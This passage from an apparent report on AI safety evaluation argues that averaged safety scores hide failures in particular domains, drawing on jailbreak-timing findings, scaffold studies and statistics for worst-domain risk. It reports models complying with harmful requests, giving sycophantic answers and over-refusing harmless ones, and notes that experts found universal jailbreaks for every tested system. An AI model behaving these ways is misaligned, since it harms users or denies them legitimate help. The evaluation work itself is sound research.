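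The safety score, the share of responses that obey the policy, averaged 73.2% over all models and domains. Domain averages ranged from 95.7% for misinformation to 24.3% for privacy and impersonation, with unqualified professional advice at 53.8%. The lowest score for any model in any domain was 8.7%, or 2 safe responses out of 23, on sexually explicit content. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best average, 86.2%, but it responded safely to only 45.5% of the privacy prompts, and no other model did better on them.

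These averages weight every domain equally, so they depend on which domains are included. If Contreras had left out privacy and impersonation, the overall average would have been 78.7%.

The differences between domains were statistically significant, but no two models differed significantly after Contreras corrected for the number of comparisons. Each model's scores varied so much from domain to domain that ten scores per model were too few to tell the averages apart. The ranking of models, which most readers would look at first, is therefore the least certain part of the results.

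Scores for one model in one domain are also uncertain. Claude Haiku 3.5's score of 45.5% is 10 safe responses out of 22, which is compatible with a true rate of about 27% to 65%. The tests ran in May and June 2025, and developers have since replaced most of these models.

The prompts were not equally hard in every domain. Contreras gave the generator extra instructions to make the sexually explicit prompts more adversarial, and supplied worked examples for the sexually explicit, hate speech and copyright domains. This may have lowered some scores, but it cannot explain the privacy result, because the generator used its default settings there. Contreras suggests that developers may allow the impersonation of public figures because they see it as satire or creative writing. As with surveillance in Bugaud's study, testers and developers may disagree about what is unsafe in the worst domain.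 A deployer that sees a separate score for impersonation can judge the issue for itself, but an average of 86.2% combines these disputed responses with undisputed failures.

All the prompts were in English. Contreras cites earlier research in which models behaved safely in English but broke the same policies in languages with less training text, so the averages could also be hiding differences between languages.

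### Uneven safeguards against misuse

Government testers have found similar unevenness by a different method. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of work on more than 30 systems. To test safeguards, the institute's experts posed as attackers and recorded how long they took to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of malicious requests. They found one for every system they tested, but on the same model, finding one took much longer for biological misuse than for other kinds. Safeguard coverage also varied within categories, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

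The institute offers two explanations. Some safeguards, such as a second model that monitors conversations, may cover only one category of misuse. Categories with few harmless uses are also easier to defend, because a strict filter turns away fewer legitimate customers. The strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on its developer's effort and hardly at all on the model's capability. Protection is therefore likely to be uneven when a company concentrates on the dangers it considers most serious.

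The report's figures of 10 minutes and more than 7 hours are the times that experts needed for two models released six months apart. Both times are for biological misuse, so they do not show a difference between domains.

A deployment's risk is a weighted sum of failure rates, so attack time cannot be included in it. A defender would learn little from an average over categories in any case, since someone who wants help with fraud has to defeat only the safeguards against fraud.

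### Gains and losses that cancel out

Safety scores can also be averaged across models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) examined how safety scores change when developers put a model inside a scaffold, which is software that organises the model's work into several steps or calls. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. One benchmark measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. In the "map-reduce" scaffold, the model splits a question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers. The table gives the share of responses that were not sycophantic.

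| Model | Direct | Map-reduce scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| **All five** | **33.8%** | **34.2%** | **+0.4** |

The scaffold changes sycophancy scores by more than 16 points for two of the five models, in opposite directions, so a developer who read only the last row would wrongly conclude that it makes no difference.

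*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier account of the same experiment, reported average gains of 2.1 to 2.5 points for the three scaffolds. It included a sixth model, Gemini 3 Pro. Gringras later removed that model's sycophancy records because a different version of Gemini had produced them. The removal changed the average but not the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4.

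This case differs from the others because the average is over five models, and a deployer normally knows which one it uses. The remedy is to publish each model's result in each scaffold. The study also contains averages over different kinds of request, which are closer to the averages over domains that developers publish.

One of its benchmarks combines 375 harmless requests, which a model should answer, with 125 dangerous ones, which it should refuse. Part of the apparent safety improvement under map-reduce, an 8.4-point rise in the combined score, came from models that had been refusing too many harmless requests. GPT-5.2, for example, cut such refusals from 57.1% to 37.1%. Meanwhile, the share of dangerous requests that Llama 4 refused fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. Because harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by three to one, that 11.2-point fall lowers the combined score by only 2.8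 points. A model can offset this by answering another 3.7% of the harmless requests.

A similar trade-off occurred on a benchmark for social bias, with a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. Accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions where the correct answer is that the passage does not give enough information, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions that the passage does answer.

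Some of the map-reduce results are measurement artefacts. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. When Gringras restored the options on a sample from two of the benchmarks, four of the five models tested recovered 40% to 91% of their losses, and Llama 4 recovered none. The sample did not include sycophancy questions, so it is still unclear why the scores in the table moved in opposite directions. Gringras also used Claude Opus 4.6 to build the test software, and says an independent team should repeat the work.

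Question format had a large effect even without a scaffold. On a matched set of sycophancy questions, 33.7% of responses were not sycophantic with multiple choice, compared with 53.3% with open-ended answers. GPT-5.2 scored highest on multiple choice and Claude Opus 4.6 on open-ended answers. The formats were also scored differently, which may account for some of the gap.

Even the same test can give different results when different teams run it. In late 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes ran the same mathematics test on the same model in the first joint exercise of the international network of AI safety institutes. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, each institute got a different result, and they traced the discrepancy to how their software read the answers and how long it allowed the answers to be. A difference between two domains is therefore convincing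 only if the testers used the same format, limits and scoring for both.

### Faces, benchmarks and hospitals

Concern about averages predates safety testing of language models. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The study became a standard argument for reporting results by group. Its groups combined skin tone and gender, two attributes that most people would think to check.

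Researchers have since looked for groups that nobody has named. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, studied 19 multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning with 36 open models. For each model, they sorted the questions into clusters on which it made similar predictions, and then measured how evenly its accuracy was spread over the clusters. If cluster i has accuracy a_i and a share w_i of the questions, and the overall accuracy is μ, they compute

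K_i = exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²), p_i = w_i K_i / Σ w_j K_j, HARMONY = −(Σ p_i log p_i) / log k,

where k is the number of clusters and b is a scale that depends on the typical spread of the accuracies. K_i is close to 1 for a cluster near the average and close to 0 for one far from it. HARMONY is the entropy of the resulting weights, and it runs from 0, when a single cluster has all the weight, to 1, when all have equal weight.

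The researchers then removed near-duplicate questions so that no type of question dominated. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. The procedure may explain part of this difference, because the researchers removed more questions from benchmarks with lower HARMONY. The share removed ranged from 5% to as many as half of the questions.

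They also followed two models through training. After an early dip, HARMONY rose steadily, meaning that the models' performance became more even, while average accuracy changed only slightly. Model size had no consistent effect. Larger models were less even than smaller ones in the Qwen and Llama families, but more even in the Gemma and OLMo families.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend publishing HARMONY next to accuracy to complement results by subdomain, but it would be a poor substitute for those results in safety reports. With the invented assistant's five domains as the clusters, HARMONY is 0.62. If the assistant failed on 6% of web tasks instead of 20%, HARMONY would be 0.60, which is slightly worse, although the assistant would be much safer. Web tasks have almost no weight in the formula in either case because they are rare and far from the average, so the small change comes from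 the other domains.

The most surprising evidence comes from testing models on data from new hospitals. Researchers had often found that models more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data, and many concluded that shortcuts rarely do harm in practice. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for parts of the new data where this pattern reverses. In one case they trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation between accuracy on the old and new data was 0.86 across all the new images, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000 (77%).

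Jarvis reports this as the best models at one hospital being the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. This means that models that had done better on the old data tended to do worse on the subset as a whole, not that the best models misread 75% of the X-rays. An invented example shows how both correlations can hold. Suppose one model is 1 point less accurate than its rival on 77% of patients and 10 points more accurate on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy is about 1.5 points higher, but a hospital that chose it for that reason would get worse results for the 77%.

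An algorithm chose the 55,000 images to make the correlation negative, and it might have found such a subset in any data. To guard against this, the researchers chose the subset with some of the models and tested it on others. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, and the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong. The largest subset that reversed the correlation was a smaller share of the other datasets, from 6% of a collection of drawings and photographs to half of a collection of online comments. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the reassuring correlation "often is" a product of aggregation, but in the published abstract they wrote only that it "can be".

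The subset did not match any diagnosis a hospital would have listed. A label for miscellaneous conditions of the lung lining applied to 68% of its images and 61% of all the new images. But models with better overall performance did worse on patients with such conditions and on those with an enlarged central chest area, so results by diagnosis would have revealed part of the problem.

Results by group can also mislead. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that an apparent gap between demographic groups may come from the cases rather than the model if one group has more conditions that are hard to see. The study therefore samples the same mix of findings and labels for every group. Neither Bugaud nor Contreras matched prompt difficulty across domains in this way, and it is unclear how one would match a request about corruption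 with one about surveillance.

### Where the average was enough

In Bugaud's test of closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 complied with none of the requests for help in six domains and with 1.7% in the seventh, surveillance. Any mixture of these seven domains has a measured rate between 0% and 1.7%, so the model's average of 0.2% would not seriously mislead anyone.

In this instance, a reader could have worked that out from the average. Failure rates are never negative, so each domain's contribution p_d r_d to the average is at most the whole average R(p), and therefore

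r_d ≤ R(p) / p_d.

With seven equally weighted domains, if the average rounds to 0.2%, no domain can be above 1.75%. The same calculation for GPT-4.1 gives a limit of about 88%, though its highest rate was 35.0%. For the invented assistant's web tasks, which make up 2% of use, the limit is 69%. A low average is therefore reassuring about a domain only if it is low compared with that domain's share of the test, and readers can check this only if the developer publishes the shares.

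Bugaud tested Claude Opus 4.7 with direct requests and tried no jailbreaks. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every system, which suggests that determined attackers would have had more success. The model's uniform record in seven domains also does not show how it would behave in an eighth.

### The missing shares of real use

In all three safety studies that break down the variation in their scores, the subject of the test mattered more than the other factor the researchers varied. In Bugaud's study, domain explained more than twice as much of the variation as the model did. Contreras found significant differences between domains but not between pairs of models. In Gringras's study, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation and the scaffold explained 0.5%. Even allowing for the contested definitions and uneven prompts, this is good evidence that a single safety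 score leaves out a great deal.

None of these studies measured how often people make the requests it tested. Bugaud gave every domain 20 scenarios and Contreras gave every policy 25 prompts. Gringras's pooled score weights each benchmark by its number of questions, so an 817-question test of common misconceptions counts for more than the 500-question sycophancy test. These weights are reasonable for comparing domains, but like those behind a developer's headline figure, they don't represent the mix of requests in deployment.

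The compliance rates also apply only once someone has made a harmful request. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with corruption and 100 ask for help with abusive surveillance. At the rates Bugaud found for open models, corruption would produce 217 harmful responses and surveillance 86, although surveillance has four times the compliance rate. If the numbers of requests were reversed, surveillance would produce 857 and corruption 22. A company that hosts a model could estimate from its own records how many requests of each kind it receives, but there may be no such records for open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers.

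## Choosing the domains and estimating the worst one

Each entry in a domain risk vector is an average over whatever the testers put in that domain, estimated from a limited number of tests. The published worst-domain risk can be too low if a domain contains a part where the system fails far more often than in the rest, and a small sample can make it wrong in either direction. Finer domains reduce the first problem but worsen the second, because the same tests are spread over more domains.

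### Failures hidden inside a domain

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, named the first problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unlabelled subsets of cases that affect how well a model performs. In one of their examples, a model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one, so the model could do well by recognising the drain. The patients without drains are untreated, and their lives may be in danger. A report that treated "collapsed lung" as a single domain would show only the overall AUC.

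The same study compares three ways of finding such subsets. Experts can write a fuller list of categories and label the test set accordingly, but they will miss any category they don't think of. An expert can also look through the model's errors for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing drains, though rare patterns are easy to overlook. The third way is to let an algorithm group similar cases, then compare the groups' error rates. This worked for the chest X-rays, where 17% of the cases in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. It failed on X-rays of arms and hands. The model did much better on images with metal implants, but the two groups contained almost equal shares of them (29% and 26%).

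Testers usually divide their data by the information already attached to it. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises evaluating all relevant subsets separately and notes that this requires data that identify them. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the failures that matter in medical imaging do not always match the information developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that some failures depend on properties of the image signal that no clinical record contains. The developer of an assistant probably knows the language of each conversation but may not know whether the user is a child. Bugaud found wide gaps between scenarios in the same domain, which suggests that a topic label can hide as much variation as a diagnosis can.

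### Who draws the lines

A developer that chooses its own domains can hide a bad one by merging it with a good one. The developer of the invented assistant could report these three domains instead of five:

| Reported domain | Share of all use | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work (coding and web tasks) | 52% | 1.15% |
| Writing and conversation (writing and low-resource languages) | 36% | 1.5% |
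| Health advice | 12% | 2% |

The worst-domain risk falls from 20% to 2%, although the assistant's behaviour has not changed. The new names sound natural, and a reader cannot recover the rate for web tasks. This would be harder to do if the developer, or preferably somebody else, had to commit to a list of domains before seeing any results.

Splitting a domain cannot lower the true worst-domain risk, because the domain's risk is a weighted average of the risks of its parts, so at least one part is as risky as the whole. A critic could keep splitting until each domain held a single prompt, and then any assistant with one repeatable failure would have a worst-domain risk of 100%. A reasonable rule is to split a domain when its parts are likely to differ in risk and some customer might use one part much more than the other, as is clearly the case for web tasks and coding.

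Each split also leaves fewer tests per domain. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women in the set, 620 are in the oldest age group, and only 6 of those 620 are Hispanic. Dividing the patients by sex, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories gives 32 groups, nearly half of which have fewer than 25 members. Evaluators tend to drop such groups or merge them into "other", which can hide a failing group as effectively as deliberate merging.

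### What a small sample can show

Suppose that an assistant passes n independent tests in a domain without a failure. If its true failure rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Random testing is a poor way to rule out rare catastrophic failures. After 200 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1.5%. It takes about 3,000 such tests to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million.

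The usual error bars do not show this. They rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed, and they extend 1.96 × √(r̂(1 − r̂)/n) on either side of the measured rate r̂. If r̂ is zero, the bar has no length, which suggests certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such bars are usually far too short for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommends other methods that are also easy to use.

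The tests must also be independent. In Bugaud's study, Claude Opus 4.7's zero compliance rates each come from only 20 scenarios, repeated three times. If the repetitions nearly always produce the same result, each rate is based on the equivalent of about 20 independent tests, and the true rate could be as high as 14%. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a paper on planning the precision of language-model evaluations, makes a similar point in its title.

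Even a very large dataset can contain too few of the events that matter. The largest hospital database that Pfohl and colleagues used has 24,638 patients aged 18 to 29, but only about 170 of them died. The model's estimated AUC was the same for this group as for patients aged 75 to 89, but the 95% interval was 0.64 to 0.80 for the younger patients and 0.70 to 0.75 for the older ones. It is therefore unclear which group the model served worse.

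### The largest of many noisy estimates

Selecting the worst domain introduces a further error, because the highest measured rate is often high partly by chance. Suppose that 20 domains all have a true failure rate of 1%, and each gets 200 tests. Each domain has a 5.2% chance of five or more failures, which is a measured rate of at least 2.5%. The chance that at least one of the 20 reaches that rate is 1 − 0.948²⁰, or about 65%. On average, the highest measured rate is 2.5%, two and a half times the true maximum.

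*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of how to correct for this bias in randomised experiments, derives a formula for two options with equal true means. With n tests of each, the larger measured mean is too high on average by about

√((σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2πn)),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of single results. For two domains that both fail 20% of the time, with 200 tests each, the bias is 1.6 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of tests halves it. The bias is negligible when one domain is far worse than the others. In the invented assistant, web tasks fail at 20% and the next domain at 6%, so with 200 tests each there is almost no chance of picking the wrong one.

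Measures of the gap between groups have the same fault. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people divided equally into between 5 and 150 groups. All six common summaries they tested, including the difference between the best and worst groups, exaggerated the true differences, and did so more as the number of groups rose because each group became smaller. With a fixed budget of tests, a developer that reports 84 categories will therefore tend to look worse than one that reports seven, even if their models are identical. This gives developers an unfortunate incentive to report fewer categories. Regulators who compare worst-domain figures between companies should insist on the same domains and similar sample sizes.

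The bootstrap, a popular way to measure uncertainty, can fail badly when applied to the variance of performance between groups. It repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. Lum and colleagues tested it on 100 simulated groups of 50 people, with identical true performance in every group. In 1,000 simulations, none of the 95% intervals contained the true variance, zero, because resampling adds noise to the sampling noise already in the data. Subtracting the variance due to sampling noise alone did not help, but when the researchers subtracted the variance due to both sources of noise, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

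### Intervals, retests and pooling

One remedy is to widen the intervals until they are likely to be correct for every domain at once. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of domains. For 20 domains with no observed failures, the upper bound in each becomes about 6/n instead of 3/n, or 3% after 200 tests per domain. This requires independent tests within each domain and a list of domains fixed in advance. A deployer who combines several entries of the vector needs the correction, but a reader who wants only an upper bound on the worst-domain risk can use the largest uncorrected limit. Whichever domain is the worst, its uncorrected 95% upper limit is correct with 95% probability, and the largest limit is at least as high.

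Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap in a way that avoids the problem above. In each resample, they record how far every group's result moves from its original value, and keep the largest movement after adjusting for group size. The 95th percentile of these movements sets the margin for all the groups, though small groups still get wide margins. The groups may overlap, which is useful for an assistant because a health question in a low-resource language belongs to two domains. They assume that the test cases are independent draws from one distribution, and their guarantee is exact only in large samples.

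The second remedy is to draw a fresh sample from the domain that looked worst. In the example with 20 equal domains, the retest would show 1% on average instead of 2.5%, assuming the new tests come from the same distribution and the developer has not changed the model. This gives a fair estimate of that domain's risk, but another domain may be worse, so a retest can show that the worst-domain risk is high but not that it is low.

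The third is partial pooling, which moves each measured rate towards the average of all the domains. In the version known as empirical Bayes, the estimate for domain d is

r̄ + (τ² / (τ² + σ_d²)) × (r̂_d − r̄),

where r̄ is the average over domains, r̂_d is the measured rate, σ_d is its standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates between domains. A precise measurement stays almost where it was, and a noisy one moves most of the way to the average. Herlihy and colleagues tested this method and two relatives on the diabetes patients. All three were substantially more accurate than separate estimates, with the largest gains in groups of 25 or fewer. Their own method, which also uses what groups have in common, such as age, produced intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones without making them less reliable.

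Pooling assumes that results in other domains are informative about this one, which is doubtful for the domain that matters most. Suppose that web tasks fail in 10 of 50 tests, the average domain has a failure rate of 2%, and τ is 3 percentage points. The standard error for web tasks is 5.7 points, so the formula reduces the measured 20% to 6%. If the true rate is 20%, the pooled estimate is 14 points too low. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the dependence on such assumptions by repeating the calculation under a set of them and reporting the range of results. A cautious developer would publish the raw counts next to any pooled estimate.

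Synthetic test data can also help when a group has few real records. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, trained a generative model on a real test set and used it to create extra records for small groups. On tabular data, this gave better estimates than the real records alone. The method depends on how well the generator has learnt a group's patterns from very few cases, and the synthetic records are unlikely to include a kind of failure that is absent from the real ones.

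### How many tests five domains need

Suppose that the developer of the invented assistant wants a 95% margin of 2 percentage points in each domain. The number of tests for a domain with failure rate r and margin m is

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / m².

For web tasks, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0004, or 1,537 tests. The developer doesn't know the rates beforehand, but if it expects none to exceed 20%, it can run 1,537 tests in every domain, or 7,685 in total. The table compares this equal allocation with a proportional one, in which each domain's share of the tests matches its share of use.

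| Domain | Equal: tests | Equal: margin | Proportional: tests | Proportional: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1,537 | ±0.3 points | 3,842 | ±0.2 points |
| Writing | 1,537 | ±0.4 points | 2,306 | ±0.3 points |
| Health advice | 1,537 | ±0.7 points | 922 | ±0.9 points |
| Low-resource languages | 1,537 | ±1.2 points | 461 | ±2.2 points |
| Web tasks | 1,537 | ±2.0 points | 154 | ±6.3 points |
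| **Average, weighted by use** | **7,685** | **±0.23 points** | **7,685** | **±0.25 points** |

With proportional allocation, the worst domain gets the fewest tests, and reaching a 2-point margin for web tasks would take 76,850 tests overall. Equal allocation also estimates the average slightly more precisely, as long as the developer weights the five results by their shares of use. This is because results in risky domains vary more from test to test, so extra tests there improve the estimate more. This would not hold for every assistant, but it weakens the argument that a developer must choose between a precise average and precise domain results.

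The 2-point margins in the table hold for each domain separately. Making all five hold together with 95% probability raises the requirement to 2,654 tests per domain, or 13,270 in total. A list of 84 domains would need about 129,000 tests even if each margin only had to hold separately.

A developer can run fewer tests by testing in stages. Once a first round gives rough failure rates, the formula requires only about 540 tests for the low-resource languages and fewer than 200 for each of the three safest domains. Even with 200 tests in each of those three, the total falls to roughly 2,700. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a framework for language-model evaluations that combines partial pooling with a rule for stopping once the estimates are precise enough. The rule must depend on precision, because a developer that stops as soon as the failure rate looks low will publish rates that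 are too low.

### Searching for the worst subpopulation

Li and colleagues offer an alternative that does not require a list of domains. They estimate the tail average over every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. This was easy to calculate for the invented assistant because its five rates were known. A real evaluator sees only one loss per test, and never the underlying risk for a given kind of conversation. The procedure has five steps:

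1. Choose the attributes Z that define subpopulations, such as topic, language and length of conversation. They can be continuous.
2. Divide the tests into several parts and set one aside. On the rest, fit a model μ̂(Z) that predicts the loss from the attributes.
3. In the part set aside, find the share α of tests with the highest predicted losses, and average those predictions. The dual formula for the tail average does this.
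4. Add the average amount by which the actual losses in that share exceed the predicted ones.
5. Repeat with each part in turn, average the results and calculate a confidence interval.

Step 4 is the debiasing step. Suppose the fitted model predicts a 7% failure rate for the riskiest tenth of the assistant's use, but 8% of the tests there fail. The step adds the missing percentage point and gives 8.0%, the correct tail average at α = 10%. In effect, the evaluator uses the predictions only to choose the group and then measures its loss directly. The final confidence interval is therefore valid in large samples even if the fitted model learns fairly slowly. If the model ranks the tests badly, however, the chosen group is not the worst one, and the estimate tends to be too low.

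The evaluator can instead report α*, the smallest share at which the tail average is still acceptable. Li and colleagues call this a certificate of robustness. A smaller α* is better because only subpopulations smaller than α* can have an unacceptable risk. They estimate α* from the predictions without the correction in step 4, and their guarantee for it weakens as α* gets smaller.

One test of the method used satellite images, where the task is to recognise 62 kinds of building and land use. Subpopulations were defined by the correct answer and by details such as place, year and cloud cover. One comparison was between two older image networks and models based on CLIP, which learnt from 400 million captioned images. The loss was cross-entropy, and the tail average covered the worst 10%.

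| Model | Average loss, images up to 2013 | Tail average, images up to 2013 | Average loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based, first version | 2.84 | 3.47 | 2.85 | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.84 | 5.05 | 3.36 | 40% |
| CLIP-based, second version | 3.07 | 3.54 | 3.08 | 48% |
| VGG-11 | 3.06 | 6.07 | 3.68 | 45% |

In each pair, the two models had almost the same average loss on the older images, but their tail averages differed widely, and the model with the lower tail average did better on later images. Two pairs are limited evidence, and the CLIP-based models may have had an advantage. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues adjusted the confidence of the CLIP-based model's predictions to raise its average loss to the level of its rivals, and they presumably did the same here. Under cross-entropy, a less confident model tends to have a lower tail average.

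Most safety tests score a response only as safe or unsafe, which limits the method's practical use for them. Li and colleagues leave such binary losses to future work because μ̂ is harder to estimate with them. They also found that their fitted model underestimated the most extreme losses, which matter most for the tail.

The search cannot find a subpopulation defined by something outside Z. If nobody had recorded chest drains, and no recorded attribute was closely related to them, the search would have missed the patients without them. The estimate can also be too low for groups smaller than α. Web tasks make up 2% of the invented assistant's use, so at α = 8% the tail average mixes them with safer conversations and comes to 9.5%, less than half the rate for a customer with only web tasks. Lowering α to 2% would cover that customer, but the estimate would then depend on about 200 of every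 10,000 tests.

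## How the shifts of deployment depart from the assumed sets

More tests can make the domain risk vector more accurate, but future use may still differ from the tests. Premise 1 requires every deployment to be a mixture of the reported domains, and premise 2 requires the distribution within each domain to stay the same. Several kinds of change can violate these premises. A different ambiguity set can include some of these changes, but the resulting bound is often too high to be useful. No ambiguity set can include a change to the system itself, because the set contains distributions of inputs and outcomes for one fixed system.

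### New uses

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and on September 29 added an appendix on dots, a new line of always-on agents that run on the same model. The original tests included agents doing browser and office tasks, which may resemble some of what dots do. But customers using dots could not safely assume that their use was a mixture of the domains in those tests.

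If deployment includes a use that the tests do not, such as advice on tenancy law, the deployment distribution lies outside every chi-squared and KL ball around the test distribution. A total-variation ball can include it, but the worst-case calculation must then allow for a failure rate of up to 100% on that use.

Evidence about how badly systems do in new domains might justify a less extreme assumption. The most systematic evidence comes from small predictive models. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from data in rows and columns. For each task, they trained models on some domains and tested them on others. The table shows how far accuracy fell for a well-tuned conventional model on six tasks.

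| What the model predicts | What differs in the new data | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly | School | 34.5 points |
| Whether a borrower will repay a home-equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.6 points |
| Whether a person on a low income has public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 points |
| Whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital | Type of insurance | 6.3 points |
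| Whether a person has diabetes | Race | 4.5 points |
| Whether a worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 points |

Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant fall in accuracy, so these figures probably overstate the average fall in a new domain. The range is more useful, because it shows that a developer who knows only that a use is new cannot tell whether accuracy will fall by one point or thirty. The developer can find out by testing the new use before launch, but not by choosing an ambiguity set.

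### The same inputs with different outcomes

The same answer to the same prompt can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. Suppose the invented assistant recommends a dose of painkiller that is harmful to people with kidney disease, and users don't mention whether they have it. If 2% of the people in the test have the disease and 10% of a clinic's patients do, the failure rate on identical prompts rises from 2% to 10%. Premise 2 is then false, even though the domain is still health advice.

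A Y|X shift is a change in the outcome Y for a given input X. It seems to be the usual kind of shift in tabular data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied natural shifts between places, periods and population groups in five datasets, using 86,000 model configurations. Performance fell significantly in 169 pairs of training and target data. In 80% of those pairs, the main cause was a Y|X shift rather than a change in the inputs.

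In a later version of the study, Liu and colleagues report that distributionally robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and that the type of model and its tuning mattered more than the choice of ambiguity set or radius. Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, including DRO with a chi-squared ball, DRO with the tail average, and group DRO, and found that none consistently beat the conventional models. Some robust methods narrowed the accuracy gap between old and new data, but partly by lowering accuracy on the old data. A model that scores 70% on both has no gap, but it is no more accurate on the new data than one that scores 80% on the old data and 70% on the new.

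The comparison is not entirely fair to DRO, because all the DRO models were simple neural networks, while several of the conventional ones were ensembles of decision trees, which are often stronger on tabular data. Still, the results give developers little reason to expect that training against a ball of distributions will protect a model from the shifts that occur in deployment.

The two studies disagree about whether accuracy on old data is a good guide to accuracy on new data. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the two, while Liu and colleagues found that they are correlated only when changes in the inputs dominate. Part of the disagreement may arise because Gardner and colleagues calculated their correlation across 15 tasks, and models tend to be accurate on both old and new data when a task is easy. A buyer comparing models for one task needs the correlation within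 that task.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the poor performance of robust methods. Many of these methods assume that either the outcome for given inputs or the inputs for a given outcome will stay fixed between environments. Both can change at once when the distribution changes for a hidden confounder, a variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome but is missing from the data.

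In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with the input inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data shows it falling. This is Simpson's paradox, which arises here because the hidden variable lowers outcomes in the environments with higher inputs. Group DRO was wrong in a similar way. Taking the worst case over environments doesn't reveal a variable that nobody recorded, but adding a recorded variable related to the confounder improved predictions. For the painkiller question, the equivalent would be an assistant that asks about kidney disease before it recommends a dose.

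Some ambiguity sets do contain Y|X shifts. For example, a ball over individual test cases can put more weight on the patients with kidney disease. The chi-squared distance from the test to the clinic is 0.08² / (0.02 × 0.98) = 0.33. The test's 0-or-1 scores have a standard deviation of 14 points, so the worst case at that radius is 2% + √0.33 × 14% = 10%, which equals the clinic's failure rate.

However, this works only if the graders knew which patients had the disease. Graders who saw only the question and the answer would have marked every response as safe, so the estimated risk would be zero under any reweighting. The same problem arises when a new guideline makes a previously sound answer dangerous. The answer was not a failure at the time of the test, so only balls that allow outcomes absent from the test results include the new failure.

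It isn't clear how often assistants face Y|X shifts, in which the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, note that these shifts are rarer in image recognition than in tabular data, because people label a given picture in much the same way everywhere. Tabular data leave out variables that matter. People who ask an assistant for advice also leave out a great deal, so health and legal advice probably resemble tabular prediction more than image recognition in this respect.

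### Users who keep trying

A user who wants the system to fail will look for the inputs on which it is weakest, and one success may be enough. If each of n attempts is independent and fails safely except with probability r, the chance of at least one unsafe response is

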